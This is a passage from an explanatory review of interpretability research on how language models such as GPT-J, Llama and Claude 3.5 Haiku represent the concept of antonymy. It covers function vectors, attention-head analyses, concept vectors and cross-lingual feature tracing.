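The second step creates prompts without the relation by shuffling the answers. For example, a prompt that pairs *hot* with *cold*, *big* with *small*, and *early* with *late* might instead pair *hot* with *late*, *big* with *cold*, and *early* with *small*. The words and layout stay the same, but no rule links the pairs.

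In the third step, GPT-J processes a shuffled prompt p̃ while the researchers replace one head's output with its average from the first step. They measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer y, which is *short* if the query is *tall*. They call the increase the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE = f(p̃ | a_ℓj := ā_ℓj)[y] − f(p̃)[y].

Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives y after the shuffled prompt. If *short* has a probability of 0.10 without the replacement and 0.15 with it, the head's effect is 0.05. These numbers are invented, but the strongest head in GPT-J had an average effect of about 0.05.

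The fourth step averages this effect over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense:

AIE = (1/|T|) Σ_t (average CIE on task t), where T is the set of tasks.

GPT-J has 448 heads, so this takes about 200,000 runs of the model.

The last step takes the ten heads with the largest average effects, the set H, and adds up their average outputs on antonym prompts:

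v = Σ ā_ℓj, summed over the heads in H.

The ten heads are the same for every task, so the antonym and capital-city vectors differ only because the heads produce different outputs on the two kinds of prompt. Most of the ten are in the early-middle layers, and they attend mainly to the second word of each example pair. For the largest Llama 2 model, Todd and colleagues used 100 heads out of 5,120.

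To use the vector, a researcher adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + v. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. Todd and colleagues usually added the vector about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J.

### What the antonym vector did in GPT-J

GPT-J is a 2021 model far weaker than current ones, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. With the function vector and no examples, it gave the expected opposite 48.2 per cent of the time, about twice as often as with the averaged residual stream. The test counted only words that GPT-J gets right with ten examples, so the vector recovered about half of the model's ten-example success. Averaged over six tasks, function vectors raised accuracy without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the largest Llama 2.

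Todd and colleagues also added the antonym vector while GPT-J continued ordinary sentences. They counted a continuation as successful if the expected antonym appeared within the next five tokens.

| Sentence to continue, with x as the test word | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
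| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A longer sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

With the vector, GPT-J defined *limitless* as "finite" and *marriage* as "divorce". These sentences look nothing like a list of word pairs, so the vector doesn't depend closely on the layout of the prompts it came from. But the intervention is crude. The sentence in the last row asks for a synonym, and GPT-J called *erroneous* a synonym for *correct*. On Hofstadter and Mitchell's view, a fluid concept yields to another reading when the context calls for one, whereas the added vector overrode the context.

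To see what the antonym vector contains, Todd and colleagues decoded it as if it were the model's final state. The five most probable words were *lesser*, *counterpart*, *wrong*, *negate* and *destroy*, which are about reversal. Most of the other vectors decoded into typical answers to their tasks. For example, the capital-city vector gave *Moscow*, *Bangkok* and *Paris*. The antonym task has no typical answers because the right word depends entirely on the query.

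The vector could still work only by making certain words more likely. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing new vectors that decode into the same words with the same probabilities. A vector that matched the original on its top 100 words reached only 4.8 per cent on antonyms. One that matched it on all of the roughly 50,000 words in the vocabulary reached 39.6 per cent, not far below the original's 48.2. The second result is hard to interpret, because matching so many probabilities comes close to fixing the whole vector, including whatever it contains besides word probabilities.

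The effect on individual queries is better evidence. For *static*, the vector gave the largest boosts to words such as *evolving*, *flexible* and *dynamic*, raising their log-probabilities by 3.7 to 4.0. It raised that of *counterpart* by only 0.4. The model thus combined the vector with the query rather than favouring the same words every time.

Two other tasks gave a similar result. When GPT-J received *z* without examples, it repeated the letter. With a vector from examples of "next item", it answered *a*, and it also continued from *Sunday* to *Monday* and from *December* to *January*. No fixed offset could produce these cycles, because adding the same offset repeatedly would never return a word to its starting point. The method failed on some tasks, including synonyms, where the vector had little effect in GPT-J. The main experiment therefore lacks the natural control for antonymy.

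### Why the vector stops working in late layers

The vector works best when researchers add it in early or middle layers, and its effect falls to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. In the largest Llama 2, the sharp drop comes after layer 48 of 80.

Todd and colleagues argue from this that the vector triggers something in later layers to compute the opposite, rather than producing the answer itself. The residual stream carries whatever is added to it through to the end, so if the vector directly raised the probability of the right words, it should work at least as well just before the final layer as at layer 9. Instead, it needs the layers in between. Ordinary word-vector offsets inside language models, by contrast, work best in late layers and do little in early ones.

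The late-layer drop alone doesn't prove that the vector triggers a computation. A vector of fixed length also has less influence if the sum it joins has grown by then, and Todd and colleagues didn't lengthen the vector in later layers to compensate. But together with the evidence from cycles and opposites, which no fixed offset can explain, the drop makes a good case for a triggered computation. Todd and colleagues write in a summary of their work that a function vector "does not directly perform a task".

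### Combining functions

If function vectors work like references to procedures, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists of words. One task was to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to give the capital of the first country. To get the capital of the last country, they calculated

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy).

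This applies the parallelogram rule to tasks instead of words. GPT-J named the right capital 60 per cent of the time with the combined vector, compared with 15 per cent with a function vector extracted for the combined task and 32 per cent with ten examples.

The same method failed for "opposite of the last word" in GPT-J and partly succeeded in larger models:

| Model | Ten examples | Vector extracted for the task | Combined vector |
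|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 53% | 26% | 17% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 67% | 43% | 47% |

GPT-J could barely do this task even with examples, so its score is little evidence of whether functions combine. In the largest model, whose score is more informative, the combined vector did slightly better than the extracted one, although both were well below the score with examples. Size didn't help with every task. In the same model, the combined vector for "French translation of the last word" scored only 17 per cent, compared with 84 per cent with examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word from a list and transforming it may depend on separate mechanisms, which would make it possible to combine the two.

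### Heads that turn words into their opposites

If the function vector only triggers a computation, some other part of the model has to carry it out. Attention heads may do part of it. A head attends to certain tokens, and a fixed matrix in its weights determines what it writes into the residual stream for each one. Researchers can study this matrix without running the model on a prompt.

In an informal study posted on an online forum in 2024, a researcher looked for heads whose matrix maps a word to its opposite. The test used 54 common pairs of opposites, such as *hot* and *cold*. For each word, the researcher multiplied its vector (taken just after the model's first layer) by the head's matrix and converted the result into a score for each of the 108 words. The head's answer counted as correct if the opposite had the highest score. Guessing would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.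 The best head in Pythia 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, was correct for slightly over 60 per cent of the words. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as *soft* for *loud* where the list had *quiet*.

The researcher judged by eye that 11 of 13 models, ranging from 70 million to 3 billion parameters, had such antonym heads. The best heads in the two smallest Pythia models instead favoured every word in the same category, whether synonym or antonym.

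The matrices of the antonym heads also had a distinctive pattern in their eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. They mostly flipped the eigenvectors with the largest effect and hardly changed their length. This resembles the mirror that Ishibashi and colleagues trained on word vectors, except that a head can flip many directions at once. The researcher tried to confirm this by changing the flipped directions directly, but the results were inconclusive.

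To test whether the heads matter when a model is running, the researcher gave four models a list of opposite pairs and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. In two of the models, the head with the best antonym score had the largest effect. In the other two, a different head had a larger effect, and the researcher suggests it may have been helping the model infer the pattern.

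A score on 108 common words can't show that a head has a general rule. The heads in Pythia 1B have 256 dimensions, so one head could in principle store all 108 mappings separately. Separate storage probably doesn't fully explain the score, because the researcher chose the words after training, so the head would have had to store a large vocabulary, not just these words. The researcher didn't test whether function vectors work by activating antonym heads, a link that would complete the account.

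### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Before function vectors, researchers mostly explained in-context learning by induction heads. If a text contains *Ann Smith* and later *Ann*, an induction head attends to *Smith* and makes it more likely as the next word. Copying of this kind can't fully explain how models do the antonym task, because the answers don't appear in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the 2 per cent of heads with the highest scores for each role. The two groups didn't overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. The scores were still related, since a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile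 for induction.

They then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. When they left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters had about as little effect as removing random heads. Earlier experiments probably overstated the importance of induction heads because some of the heads they removed were also function-vector heads. Some also measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which induction heads do affect.

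Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more abstract one. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

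These results suggest that larger models depend less on copying for antonymy. But the experiment averaged its results over many tasks, so it doesn't show how much antonymy itself relies on each kind of head.

### Improving the vectors

The ten-head recipe is only one way to build a function vector. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, start from Todd and colleagues' vector v and adjust its values, leaving the model's weights fixed. For each training pair, such as *rich* and *poor*, they add the vector while the model processes the first word and change it to make the second word more likely. The quantity they minimise is

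L = CE(y_pred, y_true) + λ‖v‖.

The first term is small when the model gives the right word a high probability, and the second penalizes very long vectors. About 20 pairs per relation were enough to improve on the original vectors when the model had to complete new pairs.

They also built vectors for relations outside their set of 118. Given *nose*:*scent*::*antenna*:?, the method inserts each of the 118 vectors in turn after *nose* and records how probable *scent* becomes. Relations that make *scent* more probable generally get a larger weight w_z, and a trained correction allows for overlap between relations. The method then inserts the weighted sum, v_C = Σ w_z v_z, after *antenna*. Three of their source lists contain a version of "opposite".

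Kang and colleagues tried this on 40 analogies between distant subjects, such as *blindness*:*sight*::*poverty*:*money*, and on 374 questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Without the combined vectors, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had the right word among its top five answers for 57.5 per cent of the distant analogies and 52.7 per cent of the SAT questions. Adding the vectors improved performance markedly.

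A fine-tuned vector is a better tool than Todd and colleagues' vector, but it is weaker evidence about how a model normally works. Their vector comes from what the attention heads do when a model processes examples. Fine-tuning searches for any vector that produces the right answers, and the model might never compute that vector by itself.

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) varied two choices in the function-vector method, using instructions such as "Find the antonym" instead of examples. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding each attention head's average output at its own layer, instead of adding the sum of those outputs at one layer, raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. Todd and colleagues had tried the same change in GPT-J and found little difference on most tasks.

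The second choice was how to select the heads. The older method measures the effect of every head separately, which is slow. Pham and colleagues worked backwards from the model's answer to estimate how much each head had drawn on the words that define the task, such as "antonym". Their method was about 500 times faster and raised accuracy by up to 19.4 points. The two methods selected mostly different heads, but the older one did about as well when Pham and colleagues selected heads separately for each task. Several sets of heads can trigger the same task, so it is risky to speak of "the" antonym heads or "the" antonym vector in a model.

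Pham and colleagues also examined 41 wrong answers on the antonym task. In 26 of them, the model gave a synonym of the expected word, such as *bad* for *evil*, or a prefix such as *un-* that could begin a correct answer. Counting these as correct raised accuracy to 96 per cent. Earlier scores, including GPT-J's, may be too low for the same reason.

### Does triggering a task show that a model has the concept?

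Suppose a program stores opposites, capitals, and past tenses in separate tables and uses a signal to select the right one. The signal could be compact, and it would work for every word in the selected table, whether the word appeared in a list or a sentence. It would have no effect if it arrived after the lookup. In all these ways it would behave like a function vector, but the program would have only stored pairs of words, not the concept *opposite*.

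Although Todd and colleagues accept that the vector doesn't contain the procedure, they claim that the model represents the task separately from any particular pair of words, and that this representation causes its behaviour. *Hot* and *cold* have little in common with *limitless* and *finite*, but one vector works for both pairs. If a model had only unconnected associations between words, no single vector could trigger the right one in each case. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) likewise interprets task vectors as encoding the idea of finding an antonym rather than specific pairs.

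That is a good argument against the suggestion that models know only familiar pairs and nothing that connects them. It doesn't rule out a table of opposites, which also connects its pairs by listing them together.

A second doubt is whether the vector encodes "opposite" or only "give a closely related word". The latter might be enough to score well, since GPT-J answered 43 per cent of Hendel and colleagues' antonym queries correctly without help. But the words that became more likely after *static* were opposites, not synonyms, and the model gave opposites even when prompted for synonyms.

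Researchers also disagree about how abstract the vector is. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. A combination of particular pairs could work on new words only if those pairs already shared some feature that represents the relation. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) supports a more abstract reading. It describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract roles instead of particular words, and finds that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors.

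Gentner's theory requires the same predicate across pairs, and a function vector is a plausible candidate for OPPOSITE. But OPPOSITE(hot, cold) is a statement about two given words, while the function vector helps a model produce the second word from the first. A model that can name the opposite of *hot* might still fail to detect that two pairs in a story stand in the same relation. Opiełka and colleagues distinguish function vectors from what they call concept vectors partly because the same relation can appear in different kinds of question.

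Testing on new words would help to distinguish a rule from a lookup table, because a table has no entry for them. Todd and colleagues tested the vector on words that were not in the prompts used to extract it, but these words came from the same list of common pairs, nearly all of which were probably in GPT-J's training data.

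## Does a model's representation of antonymy survive a change of format or language?

Todd and colleagues extracted their antonym vector from lists of English word pairs, and it also made GPT-J give opposites in ordinary English sentences. Changing the question format or the language is a harder test. Someone who understands opposites can give the opposite of *hairy* after a few examples or pick it out of four options, and a French speaker can do the same with *poilu*. If one of a model's internal vectors represents "opposite", it should be the same in all these cases.

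Results on whether a model's representation of antonymy survives a change of format or language seem to conflict. Opiełka and colleagues found that a model's function vectors for antonymy differ almost completely between a list of word pairs and a multiple-choice question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same internal components to find the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese.

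The property in dispute is invariance. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same question, defined it as

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T.

Here x is a prompt that expresses a concept, f(x) is the model's internal representation of it, and T is a set of changes that leave the concept alone, such as translating the prompt or turning it into a multiple-choice question. No real network is exactly invariant to these changes, because different words always leave some trace in the representation, so researchers measure how close a model comes. A representation can also be equivariant, meaning it changes in step with the prompt, so that a French prompt would produce something like "opposite, in French".

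### How representational similarity analysis works

Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, to find the parts of a model that come close to invariance. RSA checks whether a system's internal states resemble one another in the pattern expected if the system represented a particular property.

Suppose there are four prompts: a list of antonym pairs, a multiple-choice antonym question, a list of synonym pairs, and a multiple-choice synonym question. A researcher records one attention head's output at the last token of each prompt and calculates the cosine between every two outputs. This gives a four-by-four matrix with six useful values, one for each pair of different prompts. The table shows these values for two invented heads.

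| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Same format | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym list, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Synonym list, synonym multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Antonym list, synonym list | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple choice, synonym multiple choice | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Antonym list, synonym multiple choice | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
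| Antonym multiple choice, synonym list | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A head's concept score is the Spearman correlation between its column and the "same concept" column, which depends only on the order of the numbers. Head A's two highest similarities are for the two pairs that share a concept, so its concept score is 0.83, the highest possible when all six similarities differ. Its format score is 0. Head B has a concept score of 0 and a format score of 0.83.

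Head A's output is therefore nearly the same for an antonym list and an antonym multiple-choice question, as invariance requires. But a high score doesn't show that the model uses this output to answer. Activation patching tests whether it does.

### Seven concepts in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same prompts. The seven concepts were antonymy, synonymy, category (*apple* to *fruit*), cause and effect (*rain* to *wet*), translation, past tense, and plural. Each concept appeared as a list of English pairs, a list in French or Spanish, and an English multiple-choice question. The lists had five examples and the multiple-choice prompts had three. With 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, the study used 1,050 prompts, which gave about 550,000 pairs of prompts to compare for every head. They tested four open models, Llama 3.1 with 8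 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

They ranked every attention head in each model in two ways. One ranking used activation patching, as Todd and colleagues had done, but averaged the effects over all three formats. The other used the concept score from RSA. Summing the outputs of the top heads in the patching ranking gives a function vector, and doing the same with the RSA ranking gives what they call a concept vector.

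In the larger Llama model, function vectors grouped by format. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, even when their concepts differed. For a single concept, the vectors from a list and from a multiple-choice question had a cosine close to zero. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, but format still affected them, since those from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.55.

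Prompt format mattered much more than language. In the 2025 paper, function vectors for the same concept grouped together whether they came from English or foreign-language lists, and only those from multiple-choice prompts stood apart. The vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues used multiple-choice prompts whose answer was the word itself, so the usual difference in answers, a letter for multiple choice and a word for lists, does not fully explain the separation.

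The two rankings also picked out different heads:

| Model | Heads in both top 5s | Heads in both top 20s | Heads in both top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two kinds of head overlap little at the top of the rankings and more further down. Two random sets of 100 heads from the 5,120 in the larger Llama model would share about two, so the six shared heads are more than expected by chance. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, chance would give about 10 and 13 shared heads, far fewer than the 28 and 39 in the table. The two kinds of head also tend to be in similar layers.

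### What a cosine near zero can hide

Nearly orthogonal vectors can still contain the same concept. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a concept part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, and all the parts are at right angles to one another. Two vectors with the same format and different concepts then have a cosine of 9/10, and two with the same concept and different formats have a cosine of 1/10. These values are close to those Opiełka and colleagues report, so their results are compatible with a fixed "opposite" component that a much larger format component mostly hides.

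Opiełka and colleagues looked for a shared component in the larger Llama model by isolating three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. The outputs of these heads grouped by concept within multiple-choice prompts, but they too were nearly orthogonal between lists and multiple-choice questions. The researchers conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". But the arithmetic above also applies to these three heads, so the test does not rule out a small shared component.

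There is also evidence that the cosine between two vectors is a poor predictor of whether a vector extracted with one phrasing works on another. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) wrote eight phrasings for each of 12 tasks, including "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =" for antonymy, then extracted a vector with each phrasing and tested it on the other seven. The tests covered six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the phrasing changed. Across all tasks, the task and the cosine together explained at most 1.1 per cent more of the variation in transfer than the task alone.

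Nadaf's phrasings all name the task and call for a word as the answer, so a model has a strong hint even without the vector. The study therefore shows that an antonym vector still works when the prompt is reworded, but it doesn't test multiple choice.

### Steering with *salty*

Opiełka and colleagues also tested the two kinds of vector on ambiguous prompts. Each prompt mixed three examples of one concept, such as antonymy, with two examples of translation from English to French, and ended with a new word. Models usually translated the new word. The researchers then added a vector for the other concept to see whether the answer would change.

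For the query *salty*, the larger Llama model without a vector gave *sa*, the beginning of the French *salé*, a 49 per cent probability and *sweet* 2 per cent. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, with antonym vectors taken from each format.

| Vector | From English lists | From French lists | From multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | *sweet* +56, *fresh* +16, *bland* +6 | *su* +31, *dou* +27, *frais* +5 | opening bracket +53 |
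| Concept vector | *sweet* +49, *fresh* +8, *bland* +3 | *sweet* +54, *fresh* +9, *bland* +3 | *sweet* +35, *fresh* +12, *bland* +4 |

The tokens *su* and *dou* begin *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean "sweet", so the function vector from French lists conveyed the relation but also pushed the model towards answering in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model start its answer with a bracket, as in "(d)". The concept vectors pushed the model towards *sweet* whichever format they came from, although the one from multiple choice had a smaller effect.

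To check whether the concept vector is specific to English, Opiełka and colleagues repeated the test with Spanish antonyms mixed with translations from Spanish to English. A concept vector from English prompts made the model give the Spanish opposite, such as *muerto* for *vivo*. The vector strengthened the relation, and the surrounding prompt determined the language of the answer.

Function vectors from Spanish lists raised the probability of French words almost as much as those from French lists did. Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors contain a general "foreign language" signal. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found something similar for translation. They extracted vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each vector moved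 the correct translations of 120 English words into ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Between six and eight of the ten most important heads were the same for every target language. But a word can rise thousands of places in that ranking and still be far from the top, so this result is weaker than if the model had produced the translations.

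*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that vectors carry over between languages, here for labelling the emotion in a text. The vectors improved models' answers when the prompt already contained a few examples, but couldn't fully replace those examples.

### The limits of concept vectors

Function vectors work better than concept vectors when the format stays the same. The gap was small for *salty*, but function vectors generally produced larger gains across the other concepts and models too.

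The difference is much larger when the prompt contains no examples. In Opiełka and colleagues' 2025 paper, function vectors then reached about 50 per cent accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent in the 70B model, while concept vectors reached 14 and 2 per cent. A concept vector can make the model favour one of two relations already in the prompt, but it can hardly introduce a new one. The 2025 paper also found that vectors of either kind did little better than no vector when they were taken from multiple-choice prompts. The 2026 result for multiple choice therefore seems to depend on details of the method, such as how many attention heads go into the vector.

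The settings favoured antonyms somewhat, because in 2026 the researchers chose the number of heads and a multiplier of 10 or 15 for each model according to what worked best on antonym prompts. RSA selects heads whose outputs group by concept, so the resulting vectors would be expected to group by concept too. The steering results are better evidence, because the steering prompts were not used to produce the vectors.

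The 2025 paper adds two findings about when concept representations form. They became more invariant as the number of examples grew, with the largest improvement between one example and two. They could also be correct when the model's answer was wrong. An error on a particular word can therefore occur even though the model has identified the relation. (The method found no comparable shared representation of "previous" or "next".)

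### The opposite of *small* in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues studied a single example, in which they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of *small* with equivalent prompts in English, French and Chinese.

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes neurons hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a set of 30 million features to substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons. Only a few features are active at any time, and many of them correspond to a recognisable idea, such as smallness or a quotation in French. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced one another. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by changing the same features in the real model.

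In all three languages, features for "small" and features for "opposite" together activated features for "large", while a separate set of features tracked the language and selected the right word for it. Lindsey and colleagues found 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. So the model relied on a partly different mix of shared features in each language.

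They tested the graph by replacing one part of the computation at a time.

| Part of the computation | Change | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Antonym" features replaced with "synonym" features | A synonym of *small* in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Size features of *small* replaced with heat features of *hot* | An opposite of *hot* in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Features for one language replaced with those for another | The opposite of *small* in the new language |

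The replacement features for the operation and the operand came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the model uses one representation of "antonym" in all three languages. Changing the operation required unnaturally strong activation. The change began to work at about four times the normal level, a threshold that was about the same in each language, and the final experiment used six times the normal level.

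The "large" features still had stronger direct effects on the English words *large* and *big* than on their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

The method also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, but the "antonym" features seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, so the graph misses one of the most important steps. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The test of one adjective in three languages shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku has shared antonym features, but not how often it uses them.

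Other results suggest that models often use the same features across languages. When Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations, the features overlapped much more in the middle layers than in the first and last layers. The overlap was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, reported as a preliminary result that the overlap grows as a text gets longer. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. That fits the 2025 finding that concept vectors become more invariant after more examples. In both cases, the model seems to need some context before it forms a common representation.

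English may not be necessary for this sharing. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English as 20 to 90 per cent of the text. They also trained one on the other four languages alone. Features in the middle layers were the most multilingual in their 12-layer models, including the one without English, but not in their four-layer models. One of their test prompts asked for the opposite of *men*, but the finding is about features in general, not antonyms.

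### Why the two studies mostly agree

Lindsey and colleagues changed only the language of the prompt and found antonym features that are shared across languages and responsible for the answer. This need not contradict Opiełka and colleagues, whose function vectors also grouped largely by concept when only the language changed. Claude's separate features for the relation and the language may explain the *salty* result, because a function vector from French prompts would contain both "antonym" and "answer in French", and so produce *sucré*. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that their antonym and synonym features can be understood as function vectors.

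The remaining disagreement is about the type of question, which Lindsey and colleagues didn't vary. Repeating their analysis on a multiple-choice question about *small* would show whether the same antonym features are active when the answer is a letter.

### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also specify a task with an instruction, such as "Find the antonym", instead of a list of pairs. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions and lists of pairs produce the same representation. They used about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

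To find the heads that matter for an instruction, they needed a comparison prompt without the instruction's content. Shuffling the answers works for lists of examples but not for instructions, so they replaced each instruction with three kinds of uninformative text: strings of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. Otherwise they followed Todd and colleagues' method.

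In the best models, the resulting function vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. But among the 20 most important attention heads for instructions and the 20 for examples, only seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The overlap is small, but chance would give fewer than one shared head in the larger models.

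Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also found heads using one kind of prompt, then built vectors from those heads' outputs on the other kind. Heads found with instructions usually still made a useful vector from examples, but heads found with examples worked less well with instructions. The researchers suggest that learning from examples is more basic to language models, since models can do it before the extra training that teaches them to follow instructions.

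The paper's method didn't find a common representation, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove none exists. It didn't use RSA, so a concept vector might still be the same for "Find the antonym" and a list of opposites. Its conclusion also rests on averages over many tasks, which don't show how large the difference is for antonyms.

### Why the causal heads might differ from the invariant ones

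Opiełka and colleagues propose that the model may handle a task in two stages, detection and execution. Some heads would identify the relation the examples share, and others would use it to produce an answer in the right form. This would explain how a model can represent the concept correctly but still answer wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for the concept of a capital city activate other features that lead the model to name one. Suppressing the first group of features weakened the second.

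Concept vectors have a weak effect without examples, which is a problem for this explanation. If the execution heads depended mainly on the concept heads, a strong concept vector should be enough to activate them. The execution heads may also need something else from the examples, such as the form of the answer.

Opiełka and colleagues also suggest that the concept heads may be a backup circuit. When one part of a model stops working, other parts can compensate. Patching measures what one head adds to the answer, so it could easily miss a backup whose contribution matters only after the main circuit fails.

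A more recent experiment makes a pure backup less likely. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on sequences with patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They ranked every head by the effect of patching and separately by RSA, this time looking for heads that represented the pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across open and multiple-choice questions. Then they removed heads from the top of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads.

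Removing the top function-vector heads lowered performance by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads, with the largest gap after 12.5 per cent of all heads had been removed. For concept heads, the largest gap was 21 points, after 19.5 per cent. Averaged over the first 30 per cent of removals, removing concept heads lowered performance more than removing random heads in all 17 models. Concept heads evidently contribute to the answer even when the function-vector heads are initially intact, which a circuit that becomes active only after a failure should not do.

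But 19.5 per cent is about 1,000 heads in the larger Llama model. With so many heads removed, the two rankings probably share many of them, and these shared heads may cause some of the damage. The random sets also didn't match the concept heads layer by layer, and continuing a pattern is a different task from finding an opposite.

The split could also be partly an artefact of how researchers select heads. Patching tests one head at a time and can miss heads that matter only as a group. Opiełka and colleagues' RSA score is higher for heads that distinguish all seven concepts, so it would miss a head that represented only antonymy. Pham and colleagues also found that different sets of heads can trigger the same task.

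The choice of prompts doesn't seem to be responsible. In the 2025 paper, patching on antonym prompts in three formats and patching on English lists alone shared 89 of their top 100 heads. In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from one format into another, in all six combinations. In each, at least one of the five most influential heads was a function-vector head, and none was a concept head. When the target was a multiple-choice prompt, the largest effects were only 0.01 and 0.02, so those two combinations are weak evidence. Patching from multiple choice into English lists had an effect of 0.23, and three of the top five heads were function-vector heads. So a head's output from a multiple-choice prompt can help the model answer an open question, even though the vectors for the two formats are nearly orthogonal.

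The same heads can also be both invariant and causal. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes three heads that patching identified in a model's first layer. RSA then showed that their outputs were similar for any two sequences with the same abstract rule, whatever their tokens. That experiment changed the tokens but not the question format, so it is a milder test of invariance than the multiple-choice experiment.

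Changing the concept heads and recording the function-vector heads could separate these explanations. A researcher could give a model a list of antonyms ending in *big* and replace the outputs of all its concept heads at once with their outputs from a multiple-choice synonym question. If the function-vector heads depend on the relation that the concept heads detect, function-vector heads in later layers should shift towards their usual outputs for synonyms, and the model should answer *large*. The test has to use later layers because heads in the same layer don't receive one another's output.

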